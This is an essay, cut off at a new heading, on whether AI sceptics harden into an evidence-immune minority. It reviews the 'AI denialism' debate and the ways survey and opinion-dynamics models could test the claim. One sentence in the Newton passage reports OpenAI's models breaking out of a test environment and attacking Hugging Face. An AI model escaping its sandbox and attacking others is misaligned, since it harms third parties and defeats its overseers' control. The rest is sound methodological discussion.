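# Do AI sceptics become a hardened minority? The claim and the measurement of expert opinion on AI

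## What is claimed about AI sceptics, and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and people who follow the field disagree about how significant the advance is. The doubters are called sceptics, whether they doubt that present systems can do skilled work, that far more capable ones will arrive soon, that AI will change the economy much, or that it is dangerous.

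Since 2023, a number of writers have claimed that some AI sceptics no longer respond to evidence. Taken together, these writers argue that most people change their minds as AI systems' abilities become visible, while a small group stays sceptical whatever the systems do and gets more attention than its size justifies. Critics of the AI industry say much the same about its believers.

Opinion research can test some of this, though not easily. The main difficulty is distinguishing people who ignore evidence from people who have a good reason to find it uninformative, since neither group will change their answers from one poll to the next.

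### The charge of denialism

In 2023 a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, proposed the term "capabilities denial" for the claim that AI systems are much less powerful than they really are. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, wrote most of the post, *Capabilities Denial*, from the user's prompt.

A year later, *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024) by Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, sorted Western reactions to AI into the five stages of grief that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in 1969. His examples of denial include the claims that AI is just statistics, all hype or a passing fad. Bratton was more careful than some later writers, calling his scheme a typology, not a diagnosis. He also gave some denial credit, because precise refutations of older rule-based systems had helped push the field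 towards deep learning, the method behind today's models. He thought most AI denial differs from climate-change denial, but he still accused denialists of cherry-picking examples and moving goalposts to avoid admitting that their opponents might be right.

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, 2024), the technology journalist Casey Newton divided the debate into two camps. One holds that AI "is fake and sucks", the other that it is real and dangerous. According to Dave Karpf's summary in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Newton argued that people in the first camp are immune to evidence and that those in the second are basically right.

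The most detailed version of the charge is Yascha Mounk's *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* (2025). Mounk, who publishes the magazine Persuasion, found three grades of denialism in outlets such as The New York Times and NPR. Some articles portray chatbots as incompetent. Others call them "stochastic parrots", machines that match patterns in text without understanding it. The rest argue that enthusiasts overstate AI's effect on the economy, since the promised productivity gains have not appeared.

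Mounk treats these claims quite differently when he discusses them in detail. He thinks the charge of incompetence is plainly wrong to anyone who has used a chatbot, though he grants that chatbots still invent quotations when they cannot find the real ones. He accepts the description of how the models work and denies only that it diminishes what they can do. On the economy, he concedes that neither wholesale disruption of office work nor the productivity gains had appeared when he wrote. He argues that the benefits of large technologies arrive slowly because firms have to reorganise first and regulated professions such as medicine resist. That may well be right, but it is a forecast, and someone can make a different forecast from the same facts without denying any of them.

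Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, attributed public doubts about AI to denial in "The rise of AI denialism", which Big Think published in late 2025. He complained that pundits had been saying AI progress had hit a wall and AI was a bubble ever since OpenAI released its GPT-5 model to mixed reviews that summer. The public believed them, he wrote, because society was entering the first stage of grief over the prospect of losing "cognitive supremacy" to machines. In a second version for VentureBeat, he called the talk of a bubble a "societal defense mechanism".

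Rosenberg's best evidence is a survey from late 2019 and early 2020. Computer scientists gave a 75 per cent chance that by 2033 AI would write short, readable code for simple algorithms such as Quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. Language models could do this years before 2033, and in 2025 GPT-5 beat every human team on the problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest world finals. The specialists therefore underestimated the pace of progress, but the survey asked them only once, so it cannot show whether they later changed their minds. Rosenberg's investment figures are weaker evidence. The VentureBeat essay cites a Deloitte survey in which 85 per cent of organisations had raised their AI spending in 2025, but spending would also rise in a bubble.

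Criticism of AI sceptics grew sharper in 2026. An essayist in The Philosophical Salon wrote that dismissing language models as useless had made some sense two years earlier, when the tools were rough, but was now untenable. Newton returned to the subject that July in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Users of the social network Bluesky had told him that the story was marketing, that software has no intentions and so gives no cause for worry, and that the models were acting out hacker stories from their training data. He compared the marketing theory to climate deniers' claim that scientists are in it for the money. He judged the point about training data more irrelevant than wrong, so "denialism" is a poor label for it.

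None of these writers explicitly forecasts that sceptics will shrink to a hardened minority. The idea combines Newton's claim that sceptics are immune to evidence, the Philosophical Salon essayist's claim that their doubt was once reasonable but no longer is, and Mounk's complaint about their prominence in the media. "Minority" is the part that fits these sources least, since Rosenberg describes a whole society in denial and Mounk an "astonishing number" of people.

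Readers of LessWrong have also made the opposite forecast, that nearly everyone will come round once AI systems are plainly superior. They think the likelier problem is that people will forget they ever thought AI was dumb. If so, studying the question requires records from the time, because people cannot reliably report what they used to believe.

### Replies, and the same charge in reverse

Emily Bender, a computational linguist and co-author of the 2021 paper that introduced the term "stochastic parrots", answered Rosenberg in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender, 2026). She objects that his term turns the dispute into one about whether AI is real, whereas she is concerned about the harms of producing and using these systems, the devaluing of people's work and the power of the companies. Opponents like her, she writes, know what the industry says and reject its premises, including that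 AI is inevitable and full of promise. She was also answering the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had asked critics to try as hard as they could to make AI work before walking away. She declined because, she says, testing products for technology companies is not her job.

This answer covers part of her position. Someone who objects to how companies gather data or treat workers is making a value judgement, and no fact about what the models can do refutes it. But Bender also makes factual claims, which evidence can bear on. The essayist in The Philosophical Salon quotes the claim in *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Alex Hanna, that AI "does not work, nor is it helpful" for an overwhelmingly large portion of people, and reports a 2024 lecture in which she said that a language model is right only by chance. The same essayist finds a contradiction in the book, since Bender and Hanna call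 the tools useless while documenting the translators and illustrators who lost work to them. The two claims seem compatible, since an employer may well replace a translator with something worse because it is cheaper.

In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), Richard Stevens, a lawyer and a fellow of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, attacks the label "AI denialist". Drawing on dictionaries, he defines denialism as the systematic rejection of established facts or consensus, even in the face of overwhelming proof. Someone who said that AI systems never improve, or that nobody uses them, would meet that definition, but most critics don't say such things. Stevens also notes that Rosenberg shifts from denialism in this strict sense to denial, the ordinary human habit of playing down what is frightening, and names no one who is guilty of either. Stevens argues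 that once people accept the label, nobody has to address what the critic said.

Others objected to the sorting into camps. Benjamin Riley replied to Newton's 2024 essay by counting at least nine groups of AI sceptics. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, identified with one of them, the technical sceptics, who study what the systems can do and enjoy finding where they fail. It would be strange to call people who do this immune to evidence about AI.

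Freddie deBoer turned the accusation around in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, replying to Mounk that the hunger for deliverance through AI is emotional, not intellectual. He placed it in a long line of millenarian movements, which expect the present order to end soon, and attributed it to dissatisfaction with modern life and the natural tendency to think one's own time the most important in history. As a caution, he cited the Human Genome Project, which very clever people wrongly expected to revolutionise medicine.

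Believers in catastrophe get the same treatment, and not only from sceptics. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the investor and AI enthusiast Marc Andreessen called pessimists "naive ideologues" or opportunists. It also cites the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics lies behind techno-optimism. Bratton thinks that talk of extinction appeals to people in the industry because it makes them very important. Geoffrey Hinton, an eminent researcher who has warned of extinction, has himself attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry to being mildly depressed.

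Every side's views can be explained by motives such as fear or a longing for deliverance, but those motives don't show whether the views about bubbles or the pace of progress are correct. Fisher and Severini, who work in political science at Georgetown University, offer a more useful explanation. They trace the dispute over whether AI will transform society to three questions that technical knowledge does not settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame suits a prediction about technology, and how technology develops over the long run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that progress in any single technology speeds up and then levels off, but he predicts endless acceleration because he expects a new technology to take over each time and improve faster. A sceptic about transformation can accept every test result to date and still reject that expectation.

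### Five things a person may doubt

Much of the quarrel comes from treating doubts about different things as one doubt. There are at least five:

- **What systems do now.** Tests and everyday use bear on this directly. The articles that Mounk accuses of calling AI incompetent belong here.
- **What systems will do, and when.** Present performance is evidence, but only together with some view of why progress has happened and whether the cause will last.
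- **Whether systems understand.** DeBoer holds that the parrot description is true of the way language models work, whatever they turn out to be able to do. Held in that form, the doubt is about the nature of understanding, and a higher score does not touch it. (He also infers from it that the models will fail at particular things, and those inferences are open to test.)
- **What AI does to the economy.** A capable system may change little if firms cannot use it or regulators forbid it. A mediocre one may cost many people their jobs.
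- **Whether anyone should build it.** This turns on values and on who gains and who loses.

Evidence about what AI can do now may not change a person's mind on the last of these. Rosenberg is an example. Few people rate the abilities of AI more highly, yet he argued against AI in a staged debate at the Augmented World Expo in 2026, as the host recounts in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI XR*. Debaters don't always believe the side they argue, but his essays also warn at length that AI agents will learn to manipulate people. Similarly, a translator who thinks that companies had no right to train models on her work has more to object to when the models improve.

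Bratton relays a description of a loop, named by Blaise Agüera y Arcas after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a critic says that something is impossible, then that it does not count, then that it will soon fail, and finally that it is bad for society. Whether Marcus himself has argued this way is a separate question. If one person makes all four claims and never admits the early error, that looks like evasion. But "this is impossible" and "this is bad for society" are claims about different things. A person can be wrong about the first and right about the second, and may have believed both from the start.

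### From accusation to test

With the objects of doubt separated, the claim about a hardened minority breaks into four parts, each of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Most experts change their views as the evidence changes.
2. A small share of them do not.
3. The beliefs which those people started from do not justify their staying put.
4. They get more attention than their numbers warrant.

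Experts can change their minds. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini says that he used to regard language models as toys for research with no practical use, and that he was "very wrong". He kept his old view through GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, which he now calls groundbreaking for their time, and gave it up when language models became useful in his own work. A researcher who questioned him after each of those releases would have recorded him as a holdout, a person who keeps a view that most of the group has left. Any count of people who "do not move" therefore depends on how long the researcher waits.

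It is harder to establish whether a holdout is justified than whether there is one, as an exchange in May 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum shows. The post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cited the revenue of AI companies and a graph by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. It presented both as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, will arrive soon. One commenter, who doubts that AGI is near, was not persuaded, and replied that fast-growing revenue is what one would expect if AGI were close, but also in an investment bubble or if narrow tools simply sold well. The revenue of the AI company Anthropic had grown 300-fold in three years, to an annual rate of $30 billion. Three more years at that pace would bring it to $9 trillion and six would bring it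 to $2.7 quadrillion, in a world economy of $111 trillion. The trend therefore has to break at some point, but that point cannot be predicted from the trend itself.

The reply is right that evidence should not change a person's view if two hypotheses predict it equally well, but it is less clear that this evidence is of that kind. An opponent in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* answered that such fast growth in a company already so large had ruled out the idea that language models are just one more advance on the scale of the internet or the smartphone. The opponent also said in advance that annual AI revenue of $1–3 trillion, still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence for AGI or something as transformative. The doubter offered to bet $20, to be given to charity, that Anthropic would not reach an annual revenue rate of $200 billion by June 2027. Such bets are useful because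 they record expectations, but this one tests less than it seems to, since the doubter thinks revenue is a poor guide to AGI and could lose the bet without having to give up their larger view.

Strictly speaking, a hardened minority is a group of holdouts who no longer respond to evidence that should change their minds by their own stated standards. The standards must be their own because, in formal models of belief, two honest people with different starting points can see the same evidence and still disagree widely. This requirement also makes the group hard to identify, since few people say in advance what would change their minds.

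The two sides make opposite complaints about which views get attention. Mounk thinks that denialism makes up a depressingly large share of what respected outlets publish about AI. DeBoer thinks that the most extravagant view of AI has won the news cycle, and cites a special AI issue of The New York Times Magazine that he says didn't contain a line of real scepticism. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, a reply to Newton, argues that the industry's critics often stay shut out until the harm is obvious, and that some lose their careers over their views. Max Read, in *The AI backlash backlash*, describes a wave of hype, then a strong reaction against AI, then the beginnings of a reaction against the critics, so a tally of articles would depend on the month.

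None of these writers made such a tally, which would have to compare the share of experts who doubt a claim with the share of coverage that goes to people who doubt the same claim. The result might depend on the claim. Newspapers might often feature people who deny that chatbots can do anything useful, even if few experts agree with them, while podcasts might rarely feature people who doubt that AGI is close, even if many experts do.

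### Experts, cross-sections and panels

The denialism essays are mostly about journalists, influencers and strangers on social media, whereas the four-part claim is about experts, so it matters who counts as an expert. Surveys usually count people whose research has appeared at the field's recognised conferences or in its journals. This rule is easy to apply and keeps out pundits, but it also leaves out most economists, who know more than engineers do about productivity, and favours people who found AI promising enough to make a career of it. Fisher and Severini want a wider notion of expertise, because forecasts about AGI rest partly on views of history. It is sensible to match the experts to the claim: computer scientists for what systems do, computer scientists and economists for the economic effects, and people with a record of accurate prediction for questions about dates. Agreement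 among any group of experts could not settle whether anyone should build AI.

Most of what is known about expert opinion comes from repeated cross-sections, in which researchers put the same questions to a fresh sample each time. These show how the group changes, but not how any member of it does. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 40 doubt that machines will outperform people at most jobs by 2050. Two years later the field has 200 researchers, and 40 of them doubt it, so the share of doubters has halved from 40 to 20 per cent. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if the original 40 still doubt it and none of the 100 newcomers do. It could also happen if all the original doubters changed their minds and 40 other people took their place. Even if nobody changed their mind, a chart of the results would look as though some doubters had been persuaded and a stubborn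 minority remained.

Change that comes from people joining or leaving a group is called turnover, and it is a serious possibility in a field that has grown as fast as AI research. To rule it out, researchers need a panel, in which they question the same people again. This shows whose views changed, in which direction and how far. But members drop out, and those who are tired of defending an unpopular view may be the most likely to leave. Being asked the same question every few months may also change people's answers. In both panels and cross-sections, the wording of a question can affect the results more than any real change in opinion does. The sceptical commenter in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* mentions a case in which the form of the question changed the result by a factor of 750,000.

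Even a perfect panel survey shows only that someone kept the same view. To learn whether they should have changed it, researchers also have to ask each person beforehand what they would expect to see if they are right and if they are wrong, then question them again once the results are known.

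## Models of how a stubborn minority forms

Formal models of opinion simulate people as agents that change their beliefs by a fixed rule. These models leave out most of what matters to real experts, but the researcher knows exactly what each agent believed and what evidence it received, which no survey can establish. Under several different rules, most agents change their minds and a few do not. Those few are stubborn under some of the rules, but under others they respond to evidence as readily as everyone else.

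### Holdouts who are not stubborn

The standard rule for changing a belief in response to evidence is Bayes' rule. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, write it in terms of odds:

> odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, and 1 per cent is 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The doubter on the Effective Altruism Forum treated the revenue of AI companies as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

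Suppose one expert thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2035, and another thinks there is a 1 per cent chance. A new system then does something that both consider ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The first expert's odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, or 91 per cent, and the second's rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or 9 per cent. An interviewer who asks only whether the claim is more likely true than false will record the second expert as a holdout who ignored a striking result. After another result of the same strength, the first expert is at 99 per cent and the second at about 50 per cent.

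Both experts responded equally, multiplying their odds by ten each time. But the first expert's probability rose by 41 percentage points and then by 8, while the sceptic's rose by 8 and then by 41. A panel survey that covered only the first result would make the sceptic look five times as stubborn as her colleague, and a survey that covered only the second would reverse the comparison. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing changes in odds, but they need precise answers near zero. An expert who goes from 0.1 to 1 per cent has also multiplied her odds about tenfold, and a form whose lowest option is "under 5 per cent" would not record the change.

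None of this shows that 1 per cent was a sensible starting probability, because Bayes' rule governs how beliefs should change and provides little guidance on choosing the initial one.

A minority can also look hardened because the people who change their minds easily have left it. Suppose that in a group of 100 sceptics, 80 each have a 40 per cent chance of changing their minds in any year and the other 20 each have a 5 per cent chance. Nobody joins or rejoins the group.

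| Time | Quick to change | Slow to change | Slow share of the group | Share who will leave in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 20% | 33% |
| After 1 year | 48 | 19 | 28% | 30% |
| After 2 years | 29 | 18 | 39% | 27% |
| After 3 years | 17 | 17 | 50% | 23% |
| After 10 years | Fewer than 1 | 12 | 96% | 6% |

In the example, the yearly rate of change fell from 33 to 6 per cent although nobody became more stubborn, and even the slow sceptics keep leaving the group. An observer who saw only the falling rate might well conclude that the remaining sceptics had dug in. The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the slow sceptics slow. Some may resist evidence, while others may have started at 1 per cent.

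### Distrust of opponents' evidence

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models agents who get stuck even though they all want the truth and receive the same data. Each agent repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that option A works half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. An agent who thinks B is probably better tries it a set number of times and shares the results with everyone. An agent who thinks B is probably worse uses A, which produces no new information.

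If the agents trust each other's results completely, they always end up agreeing, usually on B. Sometimes unlucky results with B lead them all to drop it, and then they get no further evidence that could correct the mistake.

O'Connor and Weatherall then make trust depend on agreement. When Ian reports a result to Jill, she is not certain that it is real. She uses Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence:

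> new belief = r × (her belief if the result is real) + (1 − r) × (her belief if it is not)

Here r is the probability Jill gives to Ian's result being real:

> r = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − q)

The distance between their beliefs, d, runs from 0 to 1. The probability that Jill would have given to such a result before hearing from Ian is q, and m sets how fast her trust falls as they disagree more. Suppose m is 2 and q is 0.75. If their beliefs are 0.25 apart, r is 0.875 and she is partly persuaded. If they are 0.5 or more apart, r is 0.75, equal to q, and his report does not change her belief.

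Distrust can lead to more distrust. O'Connor and Weatherall describe two agents, one who gives B a 60 per cent chance of being the better option and one who gives it 30 per cent. The first tries B ten times, it works seven times, and she raises her estimate to 88 per cent. The second would have risen to about 68 per cent if he had fully trusted her result, but he discounts it and reaches only 45. Both have moved towards the truth, which is that B is better, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so he will trust her next result even less.

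They simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents under many settings, a thousand times each. Half of all runs ended in stable polarisation, 40 per cent in agreement on B and 10 per cent in agreement on A. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the figures depend on the settings, and a run counts as polarised even if only one agent holds out. The effect of m, the strength of distrust, is more informative. A higher m leaves a larger share of agents wrong, so a small group of holdouts corresponds to fairly mild distrust. When m is 1, there are no permanent holdouts, because no agent ever ignores another completely. When m is 1.1, an agent who gives B a 4 per cent chance ignores everyone who gives it 99 per cent, and can stay at 4 per cent permanently.

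Even when m is 1, agreement takes two or three times as long on average as it does with full trust. For much of that time, the group can contain a confident majority and a mistrustful minority. A survey taken then could not show whether the minority would eventually agree with the majority.

In a version of the model with stronger distrust, agents suspect that people whose beliefs are far from their own are misleading them, and they move away from whatever those people report. Polarisation becomes slightly more common, and the doubters' belief in B falls below 1 per cent. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to a finding in Cook and Lewandowsky's *Rational Irrationality* (2016) that conservatives who learned of the scientific consensus on climate change moved further from it.

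The main result holds only if doubters don't gather evidence for themselves. Agents trust their own results completely, so a doubter who tried B would start updating their beliefs again. In this model, Mollick's request that critics try hard to make AI work before they walk away would solve the problem. The request makes sense for doubts about what chatbots can do today, which people can easily check for themselves. It helps much less with doubts about when machines will be able to do most jobs, because nobody can run an experiment to find out.

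The model also contains no dishonest or careless agents, so ignoring other people's results always makes things worse, whereas in reality it can be wise. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which cigarette companies set up in 1954 and used to share misleading results selectively. They also describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which one agent is permanently biased, and the group does better if the others can learn to give its evidence less weight. AI companies publish much of the evidence about their own systems and profit when it impresses people, so some discounting is reasonable. Discounting is harder to defend if a sceptic also dismisses good results from people who don't stand to profit.

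O'Connor and Weatherall had in mind the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which two groups of doctors want to help the same patients but distrust each other's studies. They suggest asking independent researchers to review the evidence, in the hope that both groups would trust someone whose views are closer to their own.

### Agents who never change

Galam and Jacobs (2007), in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, used a model from physics to study a population of inflexible agents, who never change their opinion, and floaters, who can. In each round, the agents form new random groups of three, and the floaters adopt their group's majority view.

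Suppose that a share p of the population are sceptics, that a share a are inflexible sceptics, and that nobody on the other side is inflexible. The sceptics' share after the next round is then

> p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + a(1 − p)²

The first term comes from groups of three sceptics, and the second from groups in which two sceptics win over a floater. The third comes from inflexible sceptics whom two opponents fail to convert.

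Without inflexible agents, the initial majority always wins, and a view that starts with 45 per cent support has none left after eight rounds. If 10 per cent of the population are inflexible sceptics, and sceptics' total share starts below about 43.5 per cent, that share settles at about 11.5 per cent. Nearly all the remaining sceptics are inflexible, and everyone else agrees with each other. This is close to how critics of AI sceptics describe them.

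But it holds only while the inflexible group is small. When its share passes 3 − 2√2, or about 17 per cent, the low resting point disappears and the sceptics convert the whole population from any starting point. If 20 per cent are inflexible and nobody else agrees with them at first, a majority shares their view after 15 rounds and almost everyone does after 21.

Galam and Jacobs also put inflexible agents on both sides, which suits a debate where each side calls the other immovable. If the two inflexible shares are equal and each is below 25 per cent, the initial majority wins but cannot eliminate the minority. If each is above 25 per cent, opinion ends up evenly split regardless of the starting point. A slight imbalance can let a side win from an initial minority. With inflexible shares of 17 and 15 per cent, the side with 17 per cent wins if its initial support is above about 47 per cent.

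Xie and colleagues used a different rule in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), under which people can hold two opinions at once while they are changing their minds. When one agent states an opinion to another, a listener who does not hold it adds it to the one they have. If the listener already holds it, both agents drop any other opinion. Committed agents keep stating one opinion and never change. Above a critical share of committed agents, everyone adopts their opinion, while below it a majority with the opposite view can persist. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on such models, puts the threshold at around 10 per cent. The difference between 10 and 17 per cent comes from the models' rules of conversation, so neither figure describes real societies.

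The threshold also depends on who the committed people are. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* that a tenth as many committed people, or fewer, can change the consensus if they are the most active communicators. Partisan divisions in the population make the consensus harder to change.

Researchers use these models mainly to explain how small groups overturn a convention, as *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) describes, and in that respect the models fit AI sceptics badly. In Mistry and colleagues' model, sceptics as immovable as Newton thinks and as prominent as Mounk thinks should be unusually good at winning converts. If real sceptics fail to win them, it is probably because listeners also look at the evidence, which the models leave out by having floaters follow two companions whether they are right or wrong.

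In most of this work, the researcher also chooses the number of inflexible agents beforehand, so the models show what a hardened minority would do but not how one forms. *Dynamical Galam model* (Cheon and Galam, 2018) adds rules by which agents become inflexible and stop being so. It cites an earlier simulation in which an agent's inflexibility depends on how many times it has held the same opinion. If people harden in this way, a sceptic who has defended one view since 2023 should be harder to persuade now than she was then. In the example of the 100 sceptics, by contrast, each person stays as persuadable as before.

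### What a group gains from its holdouts

A trait that makes one person's judgement worse may still improve the group's. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued this using a model in which agents choose between uncertain options, a type of model that O'Connor and Weatherall later adapted. If everyone abandons a theory after a few discouraging results, nobody gathers the evidence that might support it. Members who start with strong opinions keep testing it for longer, so the group is less likely to settle on the wrong answer too soon. This helps only if those members eventually give up. Zollman uses the term "transient diversity" for disagreement that lasts long enough for each theory to get a fair test and then ends.

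A strong opinion in this sense need not be extreme. Suppose two researchers expect a method to work half the time, but one bases that estimate on the equivalent of 4 earlier trials and the other on the equivalent of 400. They then see it work 8 times out of 12. Both follow Bayes' rule, so the first raises her estimate to 63 per cent and the second to 50.5 per cent. A lucky run will barely mislead the second, but if her estimate is wrong, it will take hundreds of trials to change it much.

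Zollman's historical example was research on peptic ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of more than a thousand people in which he found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. On the usual account, the study persuaded researchers to drop the theory that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. If more researchers had been stubborn, they might have found the bacterium decades earlier.

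Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this story against the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong microbes, others had failed to replicate their findings, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Zollman's mechanism may still operate, but the ulcer case, its best-known example, no longer supports it. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical cases in which sharing results too widely misled a field may be hard to find.

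There is also disagreement about how much transient diversity matters. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* counts individual inertia among the things that help groups find better solutions. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever keeps a group diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* raises the question of whether diversity is the decisive factor in efficient inquiry.

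The argument applies to some AI sceptics much more than others, because holdouts help the field by producing evidence. Technical sceptics of the kind Willison describes, who look for tasks the systems fail at, are useful even if they turn out to be wrong about where AI is heading. Someone who only repeats that the systems do not work adds no evidence.

### How the same evidence can drive two people apart

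The experts at 50 and 1 per cent agreed about what the new result meant, so they had to move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues prove that two people always do so when the claim alone determines how likely the evidence is and they agree on the probabilities. They can move in opposite directions when something else also affects the evidence and they disagree about it. In one of the paper's examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the stronger player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white.

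Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a well-known 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Jern and colleagues show how this could happen without any error, although many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational. They imagine a participant, Alice, who thinks it 80 per cent likely that the death penalty deters crime, but also 80 per cent likely that most experts think it doesn't. She believes that 90 per cent of studies reach the right answer when expert opinion is correct, but only half do when it is mistaken, because researchers lean towards what experts already think.

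Two conflicting studies are therefore more probable if the experts are wrong (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) than if they are right (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). Alice thinks the experts are probably against her, so evidence that they are wrong supports her view. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which raises her probability from 80 to 88 per cent. Bob starts with the opposite view on both questions, and his probability falls from 20 to 12 per cent. Beliefs can diverge like this even without carefully chosen numbers. When Jern and colleagues drew the probabilities at random, in situations whose structure allows divergence, beliefs diverged in roughly 5 to 12 per cent of trials.

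Jern and colleagues do not claim that the participants in 1979 actually reasoned like this. They tested whether people can in an online experiment with 417 participants. Each participant saw a chart showing how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes of disease a patient had, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, Bayes' rule implied that the results should make participants more certain of their first judgement. When the researchers reminded them that the tests could not both be accurate, 43 per cent did become more certain, compared with 22 per cent in a control version. Without the reminder, the most common response, at 40 per cent, was to mistakenly become less certain. Jern and colleagues call their findings "qualified support", and the results suggest that a fair number of people reason this way and many do not.

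Test questions may have leaked into an AI system's training data, which complicates the evidence from its results. Suppose that a capable system passes a public test 90 per cent of the time and an incapable one 9 per cent of the time, but that either would pass 90 per cent of the time if the questions had leaked. Two experts both think it 50 per cent likely that a system is capable, and it passes. One thinks there was a 10 per cent chance of a leak, and she moves to 84 per cent. The other thinks there was a 90 per cent chance, and he moves only to 52 per cent. He has taken the result into account, but his suspicion is a factual claim that evidence can bear on, and a pass on a test written after the system was trained should raise his odds that it is capable by the full factor of ten.

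Ordinary Bayesian reasoning cannot account for every kind of polarisation. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that people's opinions often drift in directions they could have predicted. This cannot happen to a Bayesian, who would already have changed their opinion if they knew which way the evidence would push them. The same property can be used to test whether a series of forecasts was rational. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that even predictable drift can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how to respond to it. Much of the evidence about AI's future seems ambiguous in this way.

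### Observations that would tell the models apart

Researchers cannot use the share of sceptics over time to distinguish these explanations, because nearly all of them allow for a minority that shrinks and then seems to level off. They could learn more by varying who produces the evidence and what kind of test it comes from.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a system has some ability, and a believer thinks there is a 99 per cent chance. The system then passes a test. If the questions have not leaked, a system with the ability is ten times more likely to pass than one without it. The table shows the probability each person would give afterwards, with the believer in the second column.

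| Why she holds out | A believer runs a public test | She runs the same public test | She writes and runs a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| She started with a low probability | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| She distrusts opponents (m = 2) | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| She is 90% sure that public tests have leaked | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| She is inflexible | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In three of the four cases, the sceptic responds the same way to a believer's public test, the kind of evidence that sceptics mostly see in the news. Only the inflexible sceptic is clearly hardened, because she disregards even a test she designed. The distrustful sceptic is harder to classify, because her attitude may be a prejudice or a sensible response to sources that have misled her before. Participants would have to commit beforehand to how much a pass would mean.

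Telling whether sceptics are hardening or the easily persuaded have simply left takes longer, because researchers would need to record the same people's probabilities through several comparable results. Each new result will multiply a person's odds by less than the one before if sceptics are hardening, whereas those who remain will respond as much as they always did if the easily persuaded have left. Counting conversions is not enough, even in a panel, because each person gives up a view only once and a falling conversion rate fits both explanations.

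Models with floaters make the distinct prediction that opinions shift when people meet a different majority, even without new results. A researcher could look for this by surveying people before and after they change employers.

Zollman's useful holdouts are the hardest to recognise at the time because they differ from hardened ones mainly in their later behaviour. They keep producing tests, and they give up their view once enough results go against it. Turnover would complicate any long study of this kind, because none of these models includes younger scientists replacing older ones.

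## Historical studies of scientists who resisted new ideas

The physicist Max Planck thought that opponents of a new scientific truth are rarely persuaded, and that it gains acceptance because they die and a younger generation grows up with it. Historians call this Planck's principle. If it is right, a field can reach agreement without most of its experts changing their minds, and the holdouts in any dispute are the surviving members of the older generation.

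*Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a botanical review that ends with a remark on Planck's principle, links the principle to Planck's experience with his 1879 doctoral thesis on thermodynamics. Planck complained that the thesis made no impression on his teachers. Hermann von Helmholtz seemed not to have read it, and Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it. But Helmholtz soon recognised the importance of the theory on which Planck had built, so one of the older men in Planck's own example accepted the new idea.

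### Age and the acceptance of new theories

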